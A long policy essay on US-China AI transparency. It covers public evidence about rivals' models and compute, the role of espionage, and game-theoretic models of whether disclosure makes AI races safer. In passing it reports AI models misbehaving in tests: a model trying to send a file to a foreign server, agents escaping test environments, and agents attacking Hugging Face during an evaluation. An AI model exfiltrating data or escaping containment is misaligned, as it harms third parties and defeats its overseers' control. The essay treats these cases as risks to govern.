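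Both arguments also treat all safety information alike. Suppose that the American government knows how to stop AI agents from escaping a test environment, and that sharing this would prevent 10 units of harm to the United States from Chinese accidents but cause 4 units by helping Chinese developers compete. Sharing would then leave the United States 6 units better off. If the explanation also revealed a training method, and this caused another 15 units of harm, sharing would leave the United States 9 units worse off. In both cases, the choice depends on whether sharing would prevent more harm to Americans from Chinese accidents than it would cause by strengthening a competitor, not on how much China gains.

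Daley accepts that a leader that expected its lead to be decisive and permanent would have little reason to agree to monitoring that warned its rival. It might still want the rival to know how to contain a dangerous agent, since an accident in China could damage American systems whoever was ahead.

The United States and China could therefore begin by exchanging instructions for detecting and blocking escaped agents, common forms for reporting incidents, and designs for monitoring devices. They should withhold weapons questions, working hacking tests, and methods that make models more capable. Each government would also need technical staff to read documents before sending them, because a diplomat might not notice that a harmless-looking chart of test results revealed the size of an unreleased model.

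## Do public models and papers make institutional transparency unnecessary?

The United States and China can each learn a lot about the other's AI without negotiating, by testing released models, reading system cards and following independent researchers who count chips and study satellite images of data centres. If these sources already cover most of what each country wants to know, joint tests and reporting channels may only confirm what it has already learned.

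### Testing a rival's model without permission

CAISI published its results on DeepSeek's V4 Pro on 1 May 2026, within weeks of the model's release. It ran its own copy of the model on cloud chips, which gave it a level of control that would be hard to get in a negotiated joint test.

A public model's size does little to stop a government from running it. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run it. Any state worried about Kimi K3 can afford that many chips, though hobbyists can't.

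Outsiders can also detect misbehavior in a model they download. In October the Canadian company Cohere said that one of Alibaba's smaller open-weight models had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a test (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Cohere competes with Alibaba, so its word alone isn't enough, but anyone can download the same model and repeat the test.

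Chinese testers have a harder job because they can't download the leading American models. OpenAI doesn't allow direct access from China, and Anthropic estimates that cutting off Chinese customers has cost it several hundred million dollars in revenue, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source*. A Chinese state laboratory could probably open an account through a foreign company, but it could then test only the public version, running on the developer's computers.

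### Estimating the computing behind a model

A technical report can reveal how much computing its developer used to train a model. The usual rule of thumb is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × number of tokens

DeepSeek's report on V3, an earlier model from December 2024, gave both numbers. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. These figures imply about 3.3 × 10^24 training operations, a third of the level above which the EU presumes a model belongs to its most capable class.

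DeepSeek also reported that training took about 2.8 million hours of work by Nvidia H800 chips. At their rated speed of about 10^15 operations a second, the chips would have done about 10^25 operations in that time. They would therefore have been working at about a third of their rated speed, which is normal. This doesn't prove that DeepSeek was honest, but a false report would have needed several consistent numbers.

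Developers of closed models seldom publish parameter and token counts, so outsiders have to guess them. If each guess could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the resulting estimate of training compute could be wrong by a factor of four. For an estimate of 10^26 operations, the true figure could be anywhere from 2.5 × 10^25 to 4 × 10^26.

### Measuring data centres from space

AI chips produce so much heat that most large data centres have rows of cooling equipment outside. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers use satellite pictures to identify the type of equipment, count the units and measure their fans. They estimate each unit's cooling capacity from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products, and then calculate:

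power used for computing = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google site in Omaha, the researchers saw seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document gave a water flow that implied almost exactly the same figure.

Epoch AI thinks about 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. But its researchers once calculated an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because they had misidentified its cooling system. Epoch's method also doesn't work on Amazon's standard buildings, because they have no obvious fans outside.

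Outsiders can estimate the power and computing capacity of at least one important Chinese data centre. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia as its estimated power grew from 42 megawatts in June 2025 to 170 in August 2026. Coloured streaks in some pictures showed that the fans were turning. The estimate could be off by a factor of 1.4 either way, so the August 2026 figure could be anywhere from about 121 to 238 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that the site has the computing capacity of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, though this also depends on a guess about which Huawei chips it uses. According to Epoch AI, the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1,475,000.

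An official in any country can look up these numbers for free, but the map has large gaps. In early December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (range 30% to 79%). Globaia's *The Build-out* notes that only three of the 86 sites in an earlier version were in China, because more could not be verified from open sources.

Chip sales give a broader picture. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* describes a January 2026 database of chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, based on financial reports and analysts' estimates. The data reveal little about who uses the chips, since customers can rent them remotely. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* says that cloud companies don't publish how much computing power Chinese customers rent and, as far as its author knows, don't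 report it to the US government.

| Public source | What it shows | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable models | What a released model can do | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai | Says nothing about newer models |
| Paid access and system cards | What a model does with its safeguards on | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Developers can refuse customers and choose what to report |
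| Technical reports | Computing used in training | DeepSeek | Hard to check, and rarer for closed models |
| Satellite pictures and permits | Power and computing at a site | Large American sites, a few Chinese ones | The user is often unknown |
| Chip sales | Rough totals by company or country | Nvidia's largest customers | Misses rented computing |

The public evidence is therefore lopsided. Washington can examine the inner workings of China's open models but sees few of its data centres. Beijing can track American data centres through satellite images and building permits, but can only pay to use the models that run in them.

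### What developers have but haven't released

A released model shows only a lower bound on its developer's capabilities. The developer may already be using a better model that rivals can't download or rent.

*How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a Redwood Research post by Buck, gives examples of the delay before the public learns about AI advances. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it in March 2023. It kept the work behind its o1 model secret for about ten months before the release in September 2024. In 2026, Anthropic published test results for Claude Mythos Preview about a month after its staff began using the model.

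Buck believes competition has shortened the delay. He guesses that having an AI company's private information is now worth about as much as seeing public information 2.5 months early, and he says the median view of the company staff he has asked is similar. For 2026, a delay of one to three months between internal use and published results seems a reasonable estimate, but only one well-documented recent case supports it. That case ended with published results rather than a general release, so most outsiders still couldn't test the model.

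The delay before release matters when governments compare countries. CAISI measured the eight-month gap between V4 and the American models by release dates. If the American developer had held its model back for seven months and DeepSeek for one, the models would have been ready 14 months apart (8 + 7 − 1). If the delays were reversed, they would have been ready two months apart (8 + 1 − 7). Public tests can't show which figure is closer to the truth.

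Developers may never release some models. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with researchers about models capable of doing AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected developers to keep such models to themselves and a fifth expected a public release. One thought a company would use its best model to train cheaper ones and sell only those.

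Twenty interviews are a small sample, but the incentive is clear. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that the models a company uses internally shape what it can release later. Buck adds that a company confident of its lead would feel less pressure to release anything. Public evidence could therefore become least reliable when one side is pulling ahead.

### Developers can stop publishing

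Publishing a model's parameters is a business decision that companies can reverse. In spring 2026, Alibaba and Z.ai both announced closed models. ChinaTalk attributed the change mainly to a shortage of money, since Chinese developers have far less investment than American ones and free models don't pay for computing. Tencent's and Baidu's best models were already closed.

Alibaba has wavered on whether to publish its best models. Jordamøn (2026), in *The open-source runway*, dates its retreat to September 2025, when it kept Qwen3-Max closed, and says that it planned to keep publishing smaller models. In August 2026, TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026) described a compromise in which Alibaba would publish its next model but take a share of large users' revenue. In November, Alibaba released its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, as a closed model. Foreign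 testers can still pay to use it, but they don't have the control that CAISI had over V4.

Other developers still release open models. DeepSeek published V4 Pro in April, and Moonshot AI released Kimi K3's parameters in July, eleven days after it began offering the model online. CAISI ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own servers. Thorbecke argued in *Why China can't quit 'open' AI* in April that Alibaba wasn't yet typical, because open models had helped Chinese AI spread around the world and had the government's approval.

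American developers were less open to begin with. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already kept their best models closed, and in spring Anthropic went further by restricting who could use Mythos Preview.

Chinese companies look more likely to keep some models open than to close them all. Even then, American analysts will lose information, because companies will tend to close their best models first. Analysts will also have trouble telling whether a company stopped publishing to make money or because the government asked it to.

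### The DeepSeek surprise

DeepSeek's rise in the winter of 2024–25 is a good test of whether public information is enough. The company started a price war in China with an earlier model in May 2024. In November it let the public try an early reasoning model, one that works through a problem at length before answering. It published V3 on 26 December, with the technical report described above.

Some experts noticed V3 at once. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, praised it online the day it was released and remarked on its tiny budget. V3 also nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o on public benchmarks. SemiAnalysis later combined several of these benchmarks into one score and gave V3 94.1 and GPT-4o 95.5.

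On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model that it said matched o1. A week later, Nvidia's shares fell by 17% in a day, cutting the company's value by almost $600 billion. Many investors were alarmed by reports that DeepSeek had trained its model for less than $6 million, but DeepSeek had published that figure a month earlier in its V3 report. The report also said that the figure excluded the cost of earlier research and experiments, a caveat that much of the news coverage ignored.

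Governments seem to have been surprised too, though the evidence is second-hand. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) quotes The Cipher Brief as saying that senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations "professed to have been surprised". Intelligence agencies may have failed to warn them, or the officials may have ignored a warning. Buck says V3 was better than most people expected, including staff at American AI companies.

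DeepSeek had hidden very little, so more disclosure by China would hardly have helped. The people who could understand a technical report were probably not the ones briefing ministers and investors. Many Americans also assumed that export controls had left China further behind, which made a strong result easy to dismiss. Some investors may have understood V3 in December and seen no reason to sell until they expected others to.

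The institutions of the time did no better. The first *International AI Safety Report* came out on 29 January, two days after Nvidia's share price fell. The US government had early test results on R1 but did not publish them for months. A few analysts who read Chinese technical reports and could send a minister a two-page warning might have prevented much of the surprise, and the US could have hired them without China's agreement.

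### Won't spies find out the rest?

Governments also have intelligence agencies, which can look for what companies don't publish. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a theory of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which assumes that rivals can see enough of each other's AI projects to act. Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate the world through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, with anything from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the leading AI powers are already in this position.

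If they are right, states will watch each other with or without an agreement. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* similarly argues that China will follow American AI closely and that Americans should assume Chinese spies are skilled.

Spies can uncover some things that satellites and model tests can't, such as a secret military project or a minister's plans. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, argues that human spies will become more important as AI develops. A satellite would show only that a data center's cooling fans were running, but an informer inside the developer could report an unreleased model.

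AI Frontiers doubts this will be enough for MAIM. American analysts could count chips and data centres correctly and still miss a better algorithm, as R1 suggested. They would also have to watch many laboratories, and a breakthrough might come faster than they could report it. Spying is probably easier for China, because security at American developers is poor, while Chinese companies work closely with a state that has few limits on domestic surveillance. Each government could also plant false information to make itself look further behind.

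Spying also creates suspicion. An agent who breaks into a developer's network to see how good its model is could also steal it, so the developer's government can't tell whether the intruder came to monitor a danger or to catch up.

### A fact that both sides accept

Secret intelligence is hard to use in a negotiation. If an American president says that China has a powerful unreleased model without revealing the source, Beijing can deny it, and other governments have only the president's word as evidence.

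Public research avoids part of this problem. Anyone can buy satellite pictures of Horinger, so an American diplomat can show them to an ally without exposing a secret source. But Beijing can still ignore them or dispute the estimate.

Arms control shows what formal acknowledgement can add. In June 1979, when the United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT II treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, each also listed its own launchers. The Soviet Union declared 1,398 launchers for intercontinental missiles. American satellites had been photographing Soviet missile sites for years, so Washington learned little from this. But both sides now had an agreed starting point for measuring cuts, and Moscow couldn't later dispute its own number. The treaty never formally took effect, but both governments said they would keep to its limits and largely did so for several years.

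AI negotiators might want the same thing for large data centres. Suppose Beijing declared the power and purpose of Horinger, and Washington did the same for a comparable American site. Each could check the other's power figure against satellite pictures and question any large mismatch. The declared purpose would be new information but much harder to check. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses its computing power without knowing who the customers are.

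How much an institution could add depends on what a state is uncertain about.

| What a state wants to know | Public sources and spying | What an institution could add |
|---|---|---|
| What a rival's open-weight models can do | Public tests answer this well | Almost no new information |
| What its closed but released models can do | Public tests give a partial answer | Fuller access, with safeguards off |
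| What its unreleased models can do | System cards arrive late, and spies may find out more | Early test results, if the developer submits its best model |
| How much computing it has | Estimates are fair for the United States and weaker for China | Declared totals to compare with outside estimates |
| Whether its developers have had an accident | Victims and companies may reveal it months later | An early warning, if the government itself knows |
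| How its armed forces use AI | Mostly spying | Little, while the main channels exclude the subject |
| What its government plans to do | Published strategies, leaders' statements and spying | Promises on record, but no proof |
| What it will accept as fact | Public statements give clues | A formal acknowledgement |

Institutions already add almost no information about open-weight models, and the money would be better spent on testers and translators at home. Institutions can complement other sources on closed models, unreleased models and computing capacity, where an official answer is most useful if the rival can compare it with other evidence.

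Accidents are the strongest reason to create a new channel. Satellites and downloaded models won't reveal an escaped agent, and if the victim hasn't noticed, as in the Medicare breach, a notice from the developer's government may be the only warning the rival state gets. No amount of monitoring by Washington can replace formal acknowledgement from Beijing, because only Beijing can say what it accepts.

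## Does knowing more about a rival's progress make an AI race safer?

The case for sharing information about AI assumes that states behave more safely when they know more about each other. This assumption has exceptions in mathematical models of technology races, where two competitors who learn that they are nearly level may cut more corners on safety than they would have if they had not known.

### Two teams and a finish line

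In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called µ, and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

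A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity", a number from 0 to 1. A team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The table shows the chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from their formulas. A higher µ means the result depends more on capability and less on cutting corners.

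| Enmity | µ | Teams know neither capability | Each team knows only its own | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

To see why knowledge can be dangerous, suppose that enmity is 0.5 and both teams know that one is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the laggard can overtake it by choosing just under 0.4. Overtaking would be worth about 0.4 to the laggard, while letting the leader win would be worth only 0.3 (0.5 × 0.6). The leader can foresee this, so it lowers its safety level to 0.4, where the laggard no longer gains by overtaking. The leader still wins, but with a 60% chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so close races are the most dangerous.

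A team that knows only its own capability can be careful when it is strong, because it is probably ahead. The main danger is that a weak team wins, which requires both teams to be weak. As µ rises, the chance of this falls faster than the chance of a close race. Raising µ from 2 to 4 cuts the risk by three-quarters when teams know only their own capabilities, but by less than half when they also know each other's.

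In the last row of the table, where there is less enmity and µ is low, knowing both capabilities is safer than knowing one. Armstrong and his co-authors discuss this exception, although they state without qualification in their abstract that more information increases the danger.

Complete ignorance looks safest, but it is no longer possible. The 2013 paper's argument that AI researchers didn't know their own capability was plausible at the time, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers who can now test their models against their rivals' models know much more. Governments can therefore only choose between situations like those in the last two columns.

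### What luck changes

In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck with the S-shaped formula that CAISI used for test scores:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m × lead))

The lead is the difference between the two states' scores, and m ("decisiveness") is how reliably a lead produces a win. A state with a lead of 0.2 has a 55% chance of winning if m is 1, 77% if m is 6, and 98% if m is 20.

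When luck matters a lot, cutting corners improves a state's chance of winning only slightly, so both states stay careful. Disclosure then helps on balance, because states that learn they are far apart compete less. When even a small lead is decisive, the danger when states turn out to be close outweighs this benefit. In the main example, where enmity is 0.9 and µ is 1.44, disclosure lowers the risk if m is below 6 and raises it if m is above 6.

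Disclosure sometimes adds little risk, even in a decisive race. With the same two values, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, which don't include luck, give a risk of about 49% whether or not the teams know each other's capability.

Emery-Xu and his colleagues expect decisiveness, m, to rise as researchers learn what works. Around 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 it was clearer how to build a bomb, and the Americans were spending heavily and in secret. For AI, this pattern would make disclosure most useful early in the race and most dangerous near its end. But nobody can measure m for AI, and a government that thinks superintelligence is two years away will guess a much higher value than one that thinks it is decades away.

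Sharing scientific knowledge could make the leader of a race more likely to win. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a similar formula, in which uncertainty about the technology weakens the leader's advantage. With a lead of 1, the leader's chance of winning is 62% if the uncertainty is 2 and 88% if it is 0.5. Two rivals who worked out together how to build superintelligence could therefore make their race more dangerous without learning anything about each other.

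### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in building intercontinental missiles. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959.

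President Eisenhower had photographs from secret U-2 spy flights that gave him reason to doubt that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles, but he couldn't publish them without exposing the flights. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. That August, an American satellite returned its first photographs of the Soviet Union, and later satellites covered far more territory than the planes had. By September 1961, American intelligence agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. The United States was in fact ahead, with about 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four.

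In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, announced in a speech that American nuclear forces were far stronger than the Soviet Union's. Learning this had reassured Washington, but Khrushchev now knew that his bluff had failed, and Moscow felt more exposed. The next year he secretly sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, partly, many historians think, to make up for his shortage of long-range ones.

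Emery-Xu and his colleagues suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented the American buildup by credibly disclosing how few missiles it had. But the United States built most of its missiles after learning how few there were, and had more than 1,000 by the late 1960s. Satellites could show which missiles the Soviet Union already had, but not how many more it would order. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary for most of the buildup, said in 1967 that the United States had been insuring itself against a possible Soviet buildup and would have built fewer missiles with better information about Soviet plans.

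### Preparing for the worst

McNamara's explanation illustrates how secrecy can drive a race. A state that can't see what its rival is doing prepares for the worst it can plausibly imagine, and its preparations frighten the rival. Albert Einstein, who had urged the United States to study atomic weapons, told Newsweek in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail. But better information might not have stopped the project, because the Americans kept taking risks with the bomb after it was clear that Germany would lose the race.

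In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race for superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", in which each state would rather hold back than race if the other does too. The table shows what one state gets in their example.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

(Their own table has the 0 and the 2 the other way round. That would make holding back best whatever the rival did, which contradicts their explanation, so it is presumably a slip.)

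With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do the same. Even quite unreliable checks on compliance could therefore be good enough. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, the state would need to think its rival was more than 50% likely to hold back.

Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which doubt alone causes a race. The United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it builds one. If it doesn't, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad as losing control. It therefore goes ahead. If inspections had lowered the 20% estimate to 5%, waiting would have been safer.

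This conflicts with the earlier models less than it seems to, because the information is different. In those models, everyone is already racing and learns how far ahead or behind they are. In a trust dilemma, a state learns whether its rival is racing at all. An agreement to hold back depends on this information about conduct, which a state could provide without revealing how good its best model is.

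The argument depends on both governments agreeing about the danger. If a government thought winning against a rival who held back was worth 12, more than the 10 from mutual restraint, it would race regardless of what the rival did, and would see news of the rival's restraint as an opportunity to win.

Security experts have a similar disagreement about speed. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period in which states can't tell what their rivals can do, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage argues that racing fast is itself dangerous because it makes developers cut corners.

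### Learning that a rival is behind, level or ahead

A state that learns its rival is well behind has one less reason to hurry and can be more careful, though it may choose not to be, as the American missile buildup after 1961 shows.

In the models, the most dangerous news is that a rival is equally advanced. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the historical example of Sputnik, the first satellite, which the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. Eisenhower treated the American satellite programme as urgent only after Sputnik. The United States failed with a launch that December and succeeded the following January. As a contrasting example, they cite South Africa, which secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without starting a race. But South Africa had no neighbour close to building a bomb, so secrecy may have done little to prevent one.

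A state that learns its rival is ahead could give up, hurry or attack. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of technology races published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, suggests that the response depends largely on how hostile the rivals are. In the model, a trailing state that is weak or only moderately hostile doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and his colleagues cite earlier work in which a wider gap makes a race safer between mild rivals but more dangerous between bitter ones.

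The most worrying reaction to a rival's progress is an attack, which the simplest race models leave out. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about advanced AI in which states that had fallen behind regularly went to war. Karl Mueller, in the same collection as Kreps and Brundage, points out that leaders act on what they believe, so a state might attack a rival's AI project because it wrongly thought the project was about to succeed. Accurate information would prevent that attack, but it could provoke one if the project really was about to succeed. News of a lead can also bring rivals together. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, helped to revive the US-China talks.

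Recent experiments give some support to the idea that falling behind makes people reckless. In the game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), two companies repeatedly choose between safe development, which moves them forward by 1, and unsafe development, which moves them forward by 1.5 but adds to their risk of a setback. The company that is ahead at the end wins a prize of 100. The players were AI language models, which followed more extreme strategies than people do, so they may not be good substitutes for people in a war game.

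*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports on a similar race between people. Players' position in the race and their history with the other player helped explain their unsafe choices, while their general attitude to risk did not. These results need confirming because they came from exploratory analysis, which looks for patterns the researchers had not set out to test. The researchers also varied the level of risk to see how players would react. A direct test of disclosure would show some players their rival's progress and hide it from others. There was no sign of a published experiment of this kind by early December 2026.

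### Paying a rival with knowledge

A leader might also offer a rival its knowledge in exchange for leaving the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models two states pursuing "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race at an unknown point. In each round, a state can pay for research, which may produce a useful discovery and may also cause an accident that harms both states.

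Under the deal, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either breaks the deal, both go back to racing. The laggard gets tested technology without having to develop it, the leader is sure of reaching the breakthrough first, and there are fewer accidents because only one state is experimenting.

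Whether the deal works depends on the size of the gap. In one example, it works only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. If the laggard is one behind, it would rather try to win. If it is three or more behind, the leader no longer fears it enough to keep sharing. Paying the laggard in cash can fail where sharing knowledge works, because the gap would keep growing until the leader had no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it never agrees to stop.

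In this model, information can also help in a long race even if it does harm in a single contest, because states that deal with each other repeatedly can punish cheating, but only if they find out about it. Stafford and Trager found that the deal can sometimes hold even when monitoring is poor. For example, when the breakthrough is probably far off or accidents are very harmful, secret research may not be worthwhile for the laggard even if the leader can't detect it. If the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader can instead hand one over on a fixed schedule. But an honest leader may have an unlucky run and have nothing to hand over, which the laggard would take for cheating.

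Their precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which the nuclear powers promised civilian nuclear technology to countries that gave up the bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union never accepted such a bargain from each other, and it is hard to imagine China leaving the breakthrough to the United States while Chinese models are only months behind. American controls on chip exports also do roughly the opposite of what the deal requires.

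### Showing how careful you are

All these models are mainly about disclosing capabilities. Disclosing safety practices can have a very different effect, as the earlier example of two teams shows.

One team led by 0.2, enmity was 0.5, and both teams knew this. Racing was worth 0.4 to the leader and 0.2 to the laggard. Both teams would have been better off if both had taken full precautions. The leader would still have won, with no risk of disaster, and the result would have been worth 1 to the leader and 0.5 to the laggard.

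The obstacle is that the laggard could secretly lower its safety level to just under 0.8, overtake the leader and expect a payoff of about 0.8. But if inspectors caught it in time and both teams went back to racing, the laggard would expect only 0.2. With a 50% chance of being caught, cheating is worth 0.5 on average (half of 0.8 plus half of 0.2), the same as honesty. If the chance is any higher, cheating is worth less than honesty. The teams already knew each other's capabilities, but the race became safe only when they could also check each other's precautions.

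Each state must be able to check the other's safety level. If only the leader promises a safety level of 0.6, its rival just learns how far to cut corners to win. Learning that a rival is less careful can also make a state less careful. In an extension of their model, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that a state that cares a lot about avoiding disasters will lower its own safety when it races against one that cares less.

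Governments could exchange information about precautions before they compare test scores. Each could state whether its developers monitor the AI agents they use internally, how long they keep the logs, and who has the authority to stop a training run. Governments would learn little from these answers about who is winning, but they would still need to check them.

### Where the models fit AI badly

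The simplest models of an AI race assume that there is one winner and that only the winner can cause a disaster. But AI developers can cause harm before anyone wins, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. When Emery-Xu and his colleagues modeled a race in which the loser's carelessness could also cause a disaster, the risk rose regardless of what the states knew about each other, because each state had less to gain from its own precautions.

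States are not single teams either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another two-player model, concedes that the real race may include private companies and smaller countries. The number of teams can change how much disclosure affects risk. With an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give two teams a risk of 0% if they know no one's capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows everyone's. For five teams, the figures are 60%, 67% and 67%. Telling five teams about each other's capabilities makes almost no difference because competition has already made the race so dangerous. If American developers are mostly racing one another, Washington and Beijing could exchange perfect information without slowing them down much.

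The models also treat capability as fixed, on the grounds that races are too short for states to increase their budgets much. But information about a rival can change how much effort a state makes, and so how capable it becomes. After Sputnik, the United States increased its spending on space so much that NASA received more than 4% of the federal budget in the mid-1960s.

The models assume that disclosure is accurate, but real states and companies exaggerate. An American developer that believed DeepSeek's flattering results for V4 Pro would feel more pressure to cut corners than one that believed CAISI's. A Chinese company that tells investors it has nearly caught up may therefore make its American rivals less careful, much as Khrushchev's boasts helped speed up the American missile programme.

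Finally, information can arrive too late. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that have agreed to slow down but can see each other's internal progress only after a delay. A longer delay lets a cheat build a bigger lead before anyone responds, which makes cheating more tempting. If developers use their best models for one to three months before publishing results, a pact to slow down would need a signal that comes before those results. A notice that a developer has started a large training run would arrive sooner than any test score, and would reveal less about how capable the finished model is.
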